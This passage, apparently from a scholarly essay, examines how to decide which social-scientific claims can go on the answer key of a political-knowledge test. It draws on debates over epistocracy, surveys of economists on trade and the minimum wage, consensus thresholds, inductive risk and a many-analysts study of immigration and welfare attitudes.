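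Other narrow claims from the same study do have correct answers. For example, the tariffs raised federal revenue and diverted trade away from China. But a voter who knew both facts would still have to judge whether the tariffs were worthwhile and whether another round would have the same effects. Reiss says a general truth such as "free trade boosts GDP" would almost immediately imply a policy recommendation, while the policy relevance of a fully specified truth is much less clear.

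Economists who agree on the question can also disagree about the evidence. Reiss quotes Paul Krugman as saying there is "no evidence" that raising the minimum wage costs jobs, at least when it starts as low as it does in modern America. Krugman relies on a comparison between New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which didn't, along with later studies of the same kind. David Neumark and William Wascher, who reviewed a wider range of studies, concluded that the evidence points "quite clearly" to fewer jobs for low-skilled and directly affected workers. Some of this conflict might disappear if both sides specified the same workers and the same size of increase, but probably not all of it, because they also disagree about which studies to trust.

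Still, Reiss's definition of a robust fact gives a designer more options than the thesis suggests. A robust fact has to hold under "some variation", so facts can be more or less robust. In den Besten's account, American tariff increases reduced output both before and after the Second World War, although the size of the effect changed. "Broad tariff increases tend to reduce American output" is much narrower than "free trade raises GDP", but an American voter could use it. This narrower claim might well pass Brennan's rule, even though the overall effect of the 2025 tariffs on welfare is unclear.

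### Are basic political facts enough?

The philosopher Adam Gibbons (2021), in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, defends epistocracy without taking a side on any of this. He reconstructs Reiss's argument roughly as follows:

1. There are no uncontroversial social-scientific facts.
2. If there are none, nobody can identify a group of voters who have more politically relevant knowledge than others.
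3. If nobody can identify such a group, epistocracy isn't feasible.
4. Therefore, epistocracy isn't feasible.

Gibbons rejects premise 2. Voters can differ in how many basic political facts they know, and these facts have none of the features that make social science controversial. Experts don't disagree about them, they don't rest on moral disputes, and anyone can check them. Ordinary people sometimes disagree about them, but Gibbons replies that if any disagreement were enough to make a fact controversial, the shape of the earth would be controversial too.

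He also argues that these facts matter. Voters who don't know who enacted a policy may blame the wrong politician. Those who don't know how much of the budget goes to a programme can be misled into wanting it cut, and those who don't know the candidates' positions may vote for someone they would otherwise oppose.

A "minimal epistocracy" would use only basic political facts to decide who gets more power. Gibbons mentions three forms: a voting exam, extra votes for people who know more, and a version of the simulated oracle.

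The reply succeeds for scoring voters. Reiss's argument, as Gibbons reconstructs it, was that nobody can tell who knows more, but a test of basic political facts can show who knows more of those facts. Ahlstrom-Vij's point that test questions only need to be diagnostic also supports the reply.

The reply is weaker for the simulation, because a general test may miss the facts that would change people's minds. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) used surveys and randomized experiments to study policy-specific facts, such as whether crime is rising and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Many Americans would have held different views if they had known these facts. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect, which was greatest among people with the most general knowledge.

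Other research suggests that one kind of knowledge question can't always substitute for another. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) classified questions by whether they cover general or policy-specific facts, and whether those facts are long-standing or recent. They found that several standard results about what makes people politically knowledgeable depend on the type of question.

Gibbons could accept all this and add policy-specific questions to the test. Anyone can look up the crime rate or the foreign aid budget, so these count as basic political facts that a minimal epistocracy could include. This would be a real improvement on the usual civics test.

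Stantcheva ran three large surveys of Americans between 2019 and 2023 and found that the best predictor of support for free trade was the belief that trade makes the economy more efficient, for example through more competition and innovation. In an experiment, people who watched a video explaining the efficiency effects became more supportive of free trade, so the link was more than a correlation. A video about how trade can hurt some groups, and how the government might compensate them, didn't change views on trade but did increase support for compensation.

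The experiment shows that believing the efficiency claim affects what people want, but not that the claim is true. Because the claim is social-scientific, a minimal epistocracy would leave it off the answer key. Two voters might both know the current tariff on steel, which president imposed it and where each party stands, but disagree about whether the tariff makes the country richer or poorer. Both would get perfect scores, and the simulation would treat both as fully informed about trade, although at least one is wrong about something that matters to the decision.

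Gibbons considers the worry that knowledge of basic facts would not improve political decisions much, but he treats it as a separate objection about whether epistocracy is worth its drawbacks. That is a fair response to Reiss. But someone who uses the simulation to find out what an informed public wants can't set the worry aside, because the result depends on what counts as being informed.

### Claims that may be settled enough

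If basic facts aren't enough for an informed-opinion estimate, the designer needs some social-scientific claims. Gibbons says in the abstract that some social-scientific knowledge is uncontroversial, but sets the question aside in the paper itself.

Cyril Hédoin took it up in a 2021 reply to Reiss. In Van Bouwel's summary, Hédoin proposes giving each social-scientific claim a degree of confidence and relying only on claims above some minimum. A designer who required 90 percent confidence might keep "broad tariff increases tend to reduce American output" and drop "free trade raises GDP in poor countries". This is a sensible way to treat claims that are neither certain nor completely unresolved. But somebody has to assign the degrees of confidence and choose the minimum, and a sensible minimum depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

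Van Bouwel doubts that this refutes Reiss, because how much confidence a claim deserves depends on how general it is. Social scientists who seem to disagree are often answering slightly different questions. Van Bouwel would make the questions explicit first, and would not leave this to experts alone. Experts may know more about the trade-off between a quick fix and a long-term solution, but that doesn't qualify them to decide which a society should care about. If some citizens have no say, the versions of a question that matter to those citizens may never be tested.

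This is a useful suggestion for an answer key. People who don't know how a tariff affects wages in their town can still say they care more about those wages than about GDP. The designer could use their choice to decide which question to ask, but someone else would still have to answer it.

Reiss's standard also seems stricter than Brennan's rule requires. Reiss denies that there is any "uncontroversial" social-scientific knowledge, while Brennan asks only for claims that are "largely uncontested". Reiss says that most economists agree that Keynesian fiscal stimulus, such as extra government spending in a recession, raises GDP in the short run, but disagree about its long-run effects. The short-run claim is fairly general, relevant to policy and largely uncontested. If that's right, the answer key can include some social science, though less than Brennan seems to expect and with more qualifications.

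### What a designer can do with a contested claim

A designer who has a contested claim and a test to finish has several options.

The simplest way to handle a disputed claim is to key it, meaning to mark one answer as correct, as Buturovic and Klein did with the minimum wage. This gives every respondent a clear score and lets the claim count in a simulation. But well-informed people who reject the official answer, or have a different version of the question in mind, will look ignorant. Van Bouwel describes a study of two economic literacy surveys, one German and one American, in which Erwin Dekker and Pavel Kuchar found that some answers marked wrong were "practically right even if theoretically 'wrong'", because respondents had reasoned soundly from their own experience.

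The designer can instead narrow the claim until most experts would give the same answer. This is fairer to dissenters, and it is probably the best option when a moderately narrow version is still useful, as with American tariffs and output. But a claim can become so narrow that hardly anyone outside the field could judge it. A question about whether the 2025 tariffs diverted trade from China, for example, might mostly identify people who read about trade policy. Somebody also has to choose the qualifications, and each one makes the question longer and harder to follow.

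For a claim about a quantity, the designer can accept a range of answers. Brennan cites an estimate that immigration restrictions cost the world around 100 percent of its economic output, so open borders could roughly double it. Reiss notes that the survey behind this figure reports a range of 50 to 150 percent. A test could accept any answer in that range, so that people don't lose the point for reasonable disagreement about the exact number. But the range comes from only four models, and two of them assume that migrants are inherently as productive as everyone else. An economist who rejects that assumption might put the figure well below 50 percent and lose the point. If the designer widens the range to include every serious view, almost any answer earns the point and the question no longer distinguishes informed people from uninformed ones.

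In a simulation, the designer can run the calculation once for each plausible answer and report the range of results. In the invented minimum-wage example, that range was narrow when one question in ten was contested and very wide when five in ten were. Reporting the wide range would be honest, but a government couldn't use it to decide what to do.

The last option is to omit the claim. The legal scholar Ilya Somin supports something close to this in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*. He argues that when well-informed people clearly disagree about a policy's effects, supporting or opposing it should not by itself count as evidence of ignorance. This seems right for a test that decides who may vote, because wrongly taking away someone's vote is a serious harm and there are plenty of other questions to ask. An estimate of informed opinion loses more when disputed claims are omitted. If the designer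 omits every disputed claim about what tariffs do, the simulated public will know who imposed them and how high they are, but its beliefs about tariffs' effects could be as mistaken as the real public's.

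## Who counts as an expert and how much agreement is enough

Several of these options require the designer to know how far experts agree. The usual way to find out is a survey. Any report that "economists agree" depends on the choice of whom to survey, how to word the question, and what consensus threshold to use. The threshold is the share of experts who must agree before the designer treats a claim as settled.

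### Economists as the standard

Caplan has made one of the most thorough attempts to use economists' opinions as an answer key. His data come from the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, which the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard ran in 1996. Interviewers asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists the same 37 questions by telephone. Caplan explains in *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (2001) that the organisers drew the economists at random from American Economic Association members who had a PhD, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. Ninety-five percent of the economists were men. They were slightly to the left of the public, as 38 percent were Democrats and 20 percent Republicans, compared with 34 and 30 percent among the public.

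The two groups disagreed about most things. Caplan considered two ways this could be the economists' fault. They might believe whatever suits people with high incomes and secure jobs like theirs, or they might be ideologically committed to free markets. Both explanations can be tested. If affluence explains economists' views, rich people without economics training should share them, and if conservatism explains them, other conservatives should share them too.

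To check, Caplan pooled the two groups and fitted a regression for each question:

belief = a + b·education + c·economist + d·(income, job security, income growth, age, sex, race, party, ideology)

Here "economist" is 1 for the PhD economists and 0 for everyone else, and d stands for a separate coefficient on each item in the brackets. Caplan then took the average member of the public, raised education to the maximum, switched "economist" from 0 to 1 and kept everything else the same. He calls the resulting prediction the belief of the "Enlightened Public". The calculation is almost the same as an informed-opinion estimate, except that a doctorate in economics replaces a perfect knowledge score.

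The enlightened public would answer like the ordinary public if self-interest and ideology explained the whole gap, and like the economists if these factors explained none of it. The table shows three of the questions, which asked why the economy wasn't doing better. An answer of 0 means "not a reason at all", 1 means "minor reason" and 2 means "major reason".

| Possible reason | Public | Economists | Enlightened public |
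|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, reports that adjusting for party and ideology makes the gap between the public and economists slightly larger, if anything. He concluded that self-interest and ideology together explain at most 20 percent of the overall gap, and attributed the rest to economists' greater knowledge. The enlightened public is 90 percent of the way from the public to the economists on foreign aid, and about 70 percent of the way on taxes.

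This is good evidence against two popular complaints about economists, but it doesn't show that economists are right. The coefficient c reflects every remaining difference between economists and other people. Those differences presumably include knowledge, but also the kinds of people who choose economics and any mistaken assumptions they learn while studying it. Caplan accepts that economists might have some third bias, but thinks it unlikely. Because we normally trust experts over laypeople, he thinks critics have the burden of proof once the two main accusations have failed.

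Treating economists' answers as correct seems reasonable for foreign aid, which was only about 1 percent of the federal budget. It is less convincing for business profits, because whether profits are "too high" depends partly on what people want from an economy. When asked for the most important economic issues facing the country, 58 percent of economists and 9 percent of the public chose slow productivity growth (KFF 2019). Economists may well know more about productivity, but which issue matters most depends partly on priorities.

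Using economists as the standard also affects which political side looks informed. *Economic Bias and Ideology* applied Caplan's categories of bias to another large American survey and found that Republicans and conservatives tended to have less biased economic beliefs than Democrats and liberals. An answer key based on economists' opinions could therefore favour conservatives on these subjects, even though the economists lean slightly left.

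### The Chicago panel

The University of Chicago's business school invites its experts by name. Since late 2010 it has regularly asked a panel of senior professors at elite American universities whether they agree with statements about economic policy. The organisers try to include Democrats, Republicans and independents. Economics Observatory counts 35 men and six women on the panel, who work at and earned their doctorates from a small number of elite departments.

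Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared the panel, which then had 41 members, with representative samples of about 1,000 American households. (Zingales is a member of the panel.) On 19 questions, the share who agreed differed by an average of 35 percentage points between the two groups. The gap was widest on carbon taxes, where 92.5 percent of the panel and 22.5 percent of the public agreed that a tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars. The gap on school vouchers was only 5 points. The average gap was still 30 points between the panel and Democrats who trusted markets, the members of the public most like the panel politically.

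So far this resembles Caplan's result, but Sapienza and Zingales doubt that knowledge explains it. For three of the questions, they told a new sample that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23 to 26 percent, and the share who believed the North American trade agreement had been good for Americans rose from 46 to 51 percent. But the share who believed stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 percent.

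Economists and the public may in effect have been answering different questions about the 2009 stimulus. On the panel of economists, 92 percent agreed that it had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46 percent agreed with the first statement and 43 percent with the second. Economists apparently took the first statement literally, so that a single extra job would make it true, while the public took it to mean that the stimulus had been worthwhile.

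Economists also make assumptions that the public may not share. The case for a carbon tax is stronger if the government returns the money to taxpayers. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred fuel standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to do this. Only 17 percent said yes, and 51 percent of the others said this was because they didn't trust the government to keep the promise. If we graded these people against the panel's answers, we would count them as ignorant of economics, even though their disagreement is at least partly about whether to trust the government.

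In *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) judged the public much less charitably. They gave identically worded questions to 2,056 Americans and the 43 members of the Chicago panel, 36 of whom replied, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the panel's opinion. By that standard most of the public was "at best modestly informed", and ideology, politics and religion usually predicted people's answers better than education did. The identical wording is an improvement on the earlier study, but the two groups may still have understood the words differently.

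Nordhaus and Rivers were fairly cautious about what to score. Their main index has eight largely factual questions and leaves out questions that involve values or divide the experts. A broader index brings back three of these, on the minimum wage, the sources of inequality, and whether robots and artificial intelligence will substantially increase unemployment.

The panel's answer to that last question reversed within three years. In 2019, 42 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. In 2022, 16 percent agreed and 75 percent disagreed, so answer keys from those two years would have listed opposite answers as correct. Some of the panel may have changed their minds, but the wording had also changed. Only the 2019 version included the assumption that job training and labour market institutions stayed the same.

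To test the effect of wording, Nordhaus and Rivers asked 18 panel members whether differences in income "primarily reflect" differences in skill and effort, and asked another 16 whether they "do not primarily reflect" them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first group was close to evenly split, at −0.11. The second group rejected the negative statement, which implied a score of 0.44 for the positive one. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. A test designer who used only the first version would have called the claim contested, but might have put it on the answer key after using only the second.

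Since September 2022, the panel's organisers have used only "substantial" or "measurable" to describe the size of an effect in their polls, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page. This should make it easier to compare polls from different years, though it won't prevent the problem with negatives.

### Schools of thought

Caplan's economists and the Chicago panel were mostly trained in the same mainstream tradition, which Reiss argues makes their agreement much less impressive. In social science, people judge who is an expert from within schools of thought. Austrian economists, most of whom strongly support free markets, have their own journals and conferences. So do post-Keynesians, who develop Keynes's ideas about unemployment and uncertainty. Members of each school don't normally think that other economists, including mainstream ones, have expertise to contribute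 to their debates. Reiss concludes that no standard for judging an economist's expertise is independent of theoretical and political convictions.

The schools also tend to have their own politics. Reiss has never met a left-leaning Austrian economist and would be very surprised to meet a post-Keynesian who wasn't on the left. Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023), economists agreed less with a statement when they thought it came from outside the mainstream.

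Brennan, citing Caplan, replies that left-wing, right-wing, moderate and libertarian economists all support free trade, so their politics can't explain why they do. He says their understanding of mainstream economics is a better explanation. Reiss answers that Brennan and Caplan overlook heterodox economists, such as Ha-Joon Chang and Joan Robinson, who disagree. He attributes the mainstream consensus to conformism. Nearly all economists at top universities learned the same principles, they may share a bad method, and people who dislike the field's assumptions may never enter it.

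The reply answers the charge of party bias, and Caplan's regressions support it. It doesn't answer the charge about training, because Democrats and Republicans can learn the same mistaken model from the same textbook. But Reiss's explanation isn't enough on its own, since biologists also learn from similar textbooks, and nobody should conclude from this that they accept evolution out of conformism. It would help to know whether mainstream economists change their minds when evidence contradicts what they learned.

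Dissenting schools are sometimes right. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues mention the debate over continental drift in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the idea, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American geologists at the time would have shown strong agreement on the wrong answer.

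A designer could guard against this by reserving places for heterodox economists. Three dissenters on a panel of 41 would keep agreement below 93 percent. But the designer would then have to decide how many places each school deserves, and could make almost any claim look contested by reserving enough places for dissenters. A random sample avoids that decision but gives small schools almost no weight.

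### How the answer on the minimum wage changed

The minimum wage is a good test of whether mainstream economists change their minds. In 1987, a newspaper editorial could still cite "a virtual consensus among economists" against the minimum wage, according to the Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage?* (2021). The comparison of New Jersey and Pennsylvania that Krugman relies on appeared in 1994 and started an argument that continues today.

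The table lists four surveys. The 1992 result comes from *Raising the floor* (2020), and the others come from a Bloomberg article quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation.

| Year | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | American Economic Association members | Minimum wages substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers | 90% |
| 1992 | American Economic Association members | A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and low-skilled workers | 79% |
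| 2015 | Chicago panel | A $15 minimum by 2020 would substantially lower employment among low-wage workers | 26% |
| 2021 | Chicago panel | A $15 minimum would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states | 45% |

Economists' opinion on minimum wages clearly shifted. Even a Cato Institute paper critical of minimum wages acknowledges the old consensus "has eroded". This shift counts against the idea that mainstream economists simply repeat what they were taught.

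The size of the change is much less clear, because no two rows use the same statement. Between 2015 and 2021, the Chicago question dropped "substantially" and added "in many states", and agreement rose by 19 points. Because the wording changed, the rise doesn't show that opinion swung back against the minimum wage. Agreement was 26 percent in 2015, but many members were uncertain rather than opposed, as Chicago Booth reported at the time.

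The surveys also polled different economists. Offsetting Behaviour (2013), an economics blog, noted that 47 percent of the Chicago panel supported a $9 minimum wage, a result vastly different from every earlier survey of economists its author had seen. Some of the fall after 1992 may come from asking elite professors instead of ordinary members of the profession. A better way to track opinion is to ask similar economists about the same statements over several decades. *Consensus Among Economists 2020*, by Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez, continues a series of surveys that does this.

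Even within one survey, the share of economists who expect lower employment depends on which workers the question mentions. In a poll described by the John Locke Foundation, 84 percent of economists expected a $15 minimum wage to reduce youth employment, but only 56 percent expected it to reduce adult employment.

The newest survey is from May 2026 and was published by the Employment Policies Institute, which campaigns against minimum wage increases. Macias (2026), in *AOC-backed $30 minimum wage plan could backfire in unexpected ways, experts warn*, reports that the American economists surveyed were broadly sceptical of steep increases. OCPA, a conservative think tank in Oklahoma, cites an institute survey in which 69 percent of economists said a $15 minimum would make it hard for small businesses to survive, and 98 percent said the same of a minimum above $20. These figures don't belong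 in the table, because they concern small businesses and higher wages, and because an organisation with a strong interest in the answer chose the questions.

Still, doubts about very high minimum wages extend beyond campaigners. Jayakumar (2026), in *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled*, lists a November 2025 Economist headline saying that economists were getting "cold feet" about such wages. Research since then has been mixed. A Berkeley working paper from April 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes, found that California's $20 minimum for fast-food workers raised weekly wages by 11 percent and prices by about 1.5 percent, without reducing employment.

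Marginal Revolution's *The New Consensus on the Minimum Wage* (2025) suggests that economists are converging on a more complicated view, in which the effects differ between groups of workers and employers respond in more ways than by cutting jobs. One study it cites found that large minimum wage increases reduced employment among people with severe disabilities. The field may be heading toward that view, but Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, found that economists didn't even agree on what the existing American research showed.

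In 1978, 90 percent of economists agreed that "minimum wages reduce employment," so a designer could have marked that statement correct. Today, it probably shouldn't be on the answer key because it is too general.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose 22 of the 41 economists on a panel agree with a claim, 3 disagree and 16 are uncertain. Agreement is 54 percent if the designer counts everyone, but 88 percent if the designer counts only the 25 who agree or disagree. With a threshold of 80 percent, the claim is contested by the first method and settled by the second.

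The same thing happens with real votes. Sapienza and Zingales report the share of the Chicago panel that agreed with each of their 19 statements and the share that was uncertain or had no opinion, so the rest must have disagreed. The table applies both methods to those figures and counts a statement as settled if enough members agreed or enough disagreed.

| Consensus threshold | Settled, counting all who answered | Settled, counting only those with an opinion |
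|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| 90% | 6 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| 95% | 2 of 19 | 8 of 19 |

The number of settled statements ranges from 2 to 15 for the same votes, depending on how agreement is measured. The method matters most when few experts take a side. On one question about the size of large banks, 18 percent of the panel agreed and 77 percent were uncertain or had no opinion. Among those who took a side, 78 percent agreed.

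Experts may be undecided because they don't know the subject or because the evidence is mixed. It makes sense to leave out the first group, such as a trade economist who has never read about school vouchers. But for the second group, "uncertain" is a considered answer that should count against treating the claim as settled. If the designer of the invented panel marks "agree" as correct, a member of the public who says "not sure" loses a point for giving the same answer as 16 of the 41 experts. Unless a survey separates the two groups, counting everyone is safer.

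### Is 95 percent the right number?

A threshold above 90 percent would have kept the 1978 minimum-wage claim off the answer key. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, has argued for 95 percent. In his view, later research is very unlikely to overturn a claim that at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists accept, provided they form a large and diverse community. A small or uniform group could reach 95 percent much more easily by sharing a mistake.

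Testing claims against such a standard requires polls much larger than the Chicago panel. Vickers and colleagues set up a network in which an academic at each university emails the scientists there a link to a single statement, which takes about ten seconds to respond to. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 6,807 replied. The response rate of 34 percent was high for this kind of survey. Vickers and colleagues compare it with 25 percent for a leading survey on climate change and 15 percent for one on the origin of COVID-19.

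The survey statement was deliberately easy to agree with. It said that science has shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Overall, 93.2 percent agreed, so one of the most secure claims available failed the 95 percent test. Agreement had been 95.2 percent halfway through the survey, enough to pass, but people who replied later were less likely to agree. Agreement also fell during a February 2024 poll of astrobiologists on a different statement, from 89.7 percent after two days to 86.5 percent at the end.

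A lack of relevant expertise doesn't seem to explain the result, since 93.5 percent of physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest other reasons. Some scientists think nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said that a virus triggers the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses also help cause it. Others may have chosen "neutral" to avoid answering, or may enjoy being contrary.

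Wording mattered a great deal in Argentina, where only 78 percent of scientists at the main public research institution agreed that it was "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. The phrase is awkward there, and the local organiser had introduced herself as a philosopher, which may have led people to look for a philosophical subtlety. When the researchers asked scientists at the same institution six months later whether "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, all but one of the 143 who replied agreed. It is unlikely that many scientists there had changed their minds between the two surveys.

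Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend using a baseline instead of a fixed percentage. If this method produces 93 percent agreement for an obvious truth, a similar result for a similarly worded statement about climate change should count as a solid consensus. The comparison works only if the researchers keep the method the same, including how they treat neutral votes and whether "strongly agree" counts for more than "agree". Vickers and colleagues have since expanded the network to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, partly to compare regions and fields.

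A large poll also shows how common dissent is. Campaigners against a scientific consensus often publish long lists of scientists who reject it. With 50,000 scientists in the network, a 40 percent response rate and 93 percent agreement would still leave about 1,400 respondents who didn't agree. A list of 1,000 names is therefore weak evidence of a real dispute, unless the people on it are specialists from a small field.

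The baseline seems better than a fixed 95 percent, but someone still has to choose the obvious truth to measure against and decide how far below the baseline a claim can fall before it counts as contested. With any precise threshold, one member of a small panel could also decide whether an answer goes on the key. On a panel of 41 economists, for example, 39 votes would meet a 95 percent threshold (95.1 percent) and 38 would not (92.7 percent).

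## Whether experts' values shape their findings

When a poll asks experts whether they agree with a claim, each expert has to judge how likely the claim is to be true and how likely it needs to be before agreeing is reasonable. Experts who read the evidence the same way can still give different answers, because some worry more about accepting a false claim and others about rejecting a true one. Philosophers call the risk of either mistake inductive risk. Experts' values may also influence how they analyse the data, and so how likely they think the claim is.

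### How sure an expert needs to be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

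Statistical tests involve the same judgement. Researchers often use a 5 percent significance level, which means that when there is no effect, the test will wrongly find an effect about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. A shared convention stops individual researchers from changing the threshold to suit their politics, but it also sets the same threshold for the drug as for the belt buckles.

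The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, holds in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. On this view, a scientist may demand more evidence that a drug is safe because patients could die, but may not call it safe because the manufacturer is paying for the research.

Rudner gives no formula, but a simple one follows from comparing the expected losses from the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the loss from accepting it if it is false, and R the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Correct answers cause no loss. "Rejecting" a claim here only means not treating it as established.

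- The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × A.
- The expected cost of rejecting is p × R.

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A < p × R. Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + R), so the expert should accept the claim when

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, both think it 80 percent likely that a $20 minimum wage would noticeably reduce employment. Wrongly accepting this claim might deny low-paid workers a raise, and wrongly rejecting it might cause some of them to lose their jobs. Ana thinks the two errors would be equally bad, so her threshold for accepting the claim is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 percent, and she accepts it. Ben thinks wrongly accepting it would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so his threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent, and he doesn't accept it.

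| How bad false acceptance is, compared with false rejection | Bar | Answer of an expert who thinks the claim 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth as bad | 10% | Accept |
| Equally bad | 50% | Accept |
| Nine times as bad | 90% | Don't accept |
| Nineteen times as bad | 95% | Don't accept |

This can distort a poll in either direction. If a panel of 41 economists has 30 members like Ana and 11 like Ben, 73 percent will agree with the claim, and a designer who requires 80 percent for consensus will call it contested, even though all 41 read the evidence the same way. If all 41 are like Ana and think some other claim is only 55 percent likely, they will all agree with it, and the designer will see a perfect consensus.

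### Could experts just report probabilities?

One solution is for Ana and Ben both to say "80 percent" and leave the decision about acceptance to someone else. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this in a reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them.

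Jeffrey's best argument is that the seriousness of a mistake depends on what people do with the hypothesis. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. A general scientific law is relevant to so many decisions that it makes no sense to speak of *the* seriousness of getting it wrong.

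In Jeffrey's account, the person making the decision combines the scientist's probability with their own values. One of his examples is someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake, who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break (an 80 percent chance of holding). If this skater considers a soaking as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, they should try the ice, but a second skater who considers the soaking nine times as bad should stay off. Like Ana and Ben, the two skaters would agree about how likely the ice is to hold.

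Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 percent, and so has made a value judgement after all. This does not seem to follow, because someone can be 80 percent confident that it will rain without investigating and accepting a further hypothesis about their own confidence.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of the defence is that having a degree of belief may not involve a value judgement, but announcing one to a policymaker is an act with consequences. Advisers also can't always choose how they report their confidence. If an official scale offers only "likely" and "very likely", an adviser whose confidence falls near the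 boundary has to consider whether overstating or understating it would do more harm.

Gregor Betz, another philosopher, defends value-free advice differently, arguing that scientists can hedge their statements until no reasonable person would doubt them, for example by giving a wide range instead of a single number. This would work for many reports, but someone still has to decide how wide the range should be, and a very wide range may be useless to the person who asked.

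Douglas's work suggests a more serious difficulty. Before researchers have a probability to report, they have already chosen which data to trust, how to classify borderline cases and which statistical model to use. An error in any of these choices can favour one conclusion, and nobody can attach a separate probability to each choice.

Reporting probabilities still seems better than reporting agreement. It would have shown that Ana and Ben read the evidence the same way, and it lets the designer set one bar for everyone. But an answer key that allows only "true" or "false" can't record "80 percent". A designer who writes "true" has set the bar below 80 percent for everyone who takes the test, and people like Ben will lose the point without being wrong about any fact.

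Jeffrey's vaccine example also suggests that a claim might belong on one answer key but not another. A mistake in the key does more harm in a voting test than in an anonymous survey, so under the formula, the designer of the voting test should require a much higher probability before treating the claim as settled.

### One dataset and 71 teams

Experiments can test how much researchers' choices affect their results. In the largest such experiment on a political subject, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 2022) gave many teams of social scientists the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes.

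The organisers recruited researchers through an open call. Of these researchers, 83 percent had taught data analysis, and 70 percent had published on the topic or on a relevant method. Each team had up to three members and began by reproducing a well-known earlier study, which had found that immigration mostly had no effect. The teams then designed the best test they could. They had survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five years between 1985 and 2016, with six questions on whether the government should provide things like jobs, health care and housing. They also had figures on immigrants' share of the population and on yearly net migration.

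The organisers tried to remove the usual incentives to favour particular results. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, and teams submitted their plans before running their models. Seventy-three teams completed the study. One concluded that the data couldn't be used to test the hypothesis, and another's models didn't produce numerical results. That left 158 researchers in 71 teams, who produced 1,253 statistical models.

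About a quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, meaning that immigration reduced support for social programmes, while 16.9 percent were positive and significant. A little over half were not clearly different from zero. The teams also stated 89 conclusions in words, with some teams giving separate ones for the two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

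No two teams made all the same major decisions. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions and characteristics that several teams shared, including their expertise and choice of model, but these left 95.2 percent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. They found no significant link between the results and the researchers' skills, their views on immigration or their prior belief in the hypothesis.

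The sociologist Per Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thought the headline made social science look worse than it is. He pointed out that the teams were really testing several hypotheses, since immigration might affect support for pensions differently from support for housing. Much of the variation was between models from the same team, and the original study's own estimates had varied about as widely. Most estimates were also close to zero, which matches that study's conclusion. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They hadn't set out to find the best test or to replicate the earlier result.

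Both sides have a point. Engzell's criticism resembles Van Bouwel's point about slightly different questions. But someone writing an answer key would face the same vague question as the teams. Sixty-one percent of the teams' conclusions rejected the hypothesis, or 70 percent if we leave out those that called it untestable. Neither figure would meet an 80 percent consensus threshold. If the answer key's writer had relied on a single competent team, the answer could have been "true", "false" or "can't tell".

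### Did the teams' politics explain their results?

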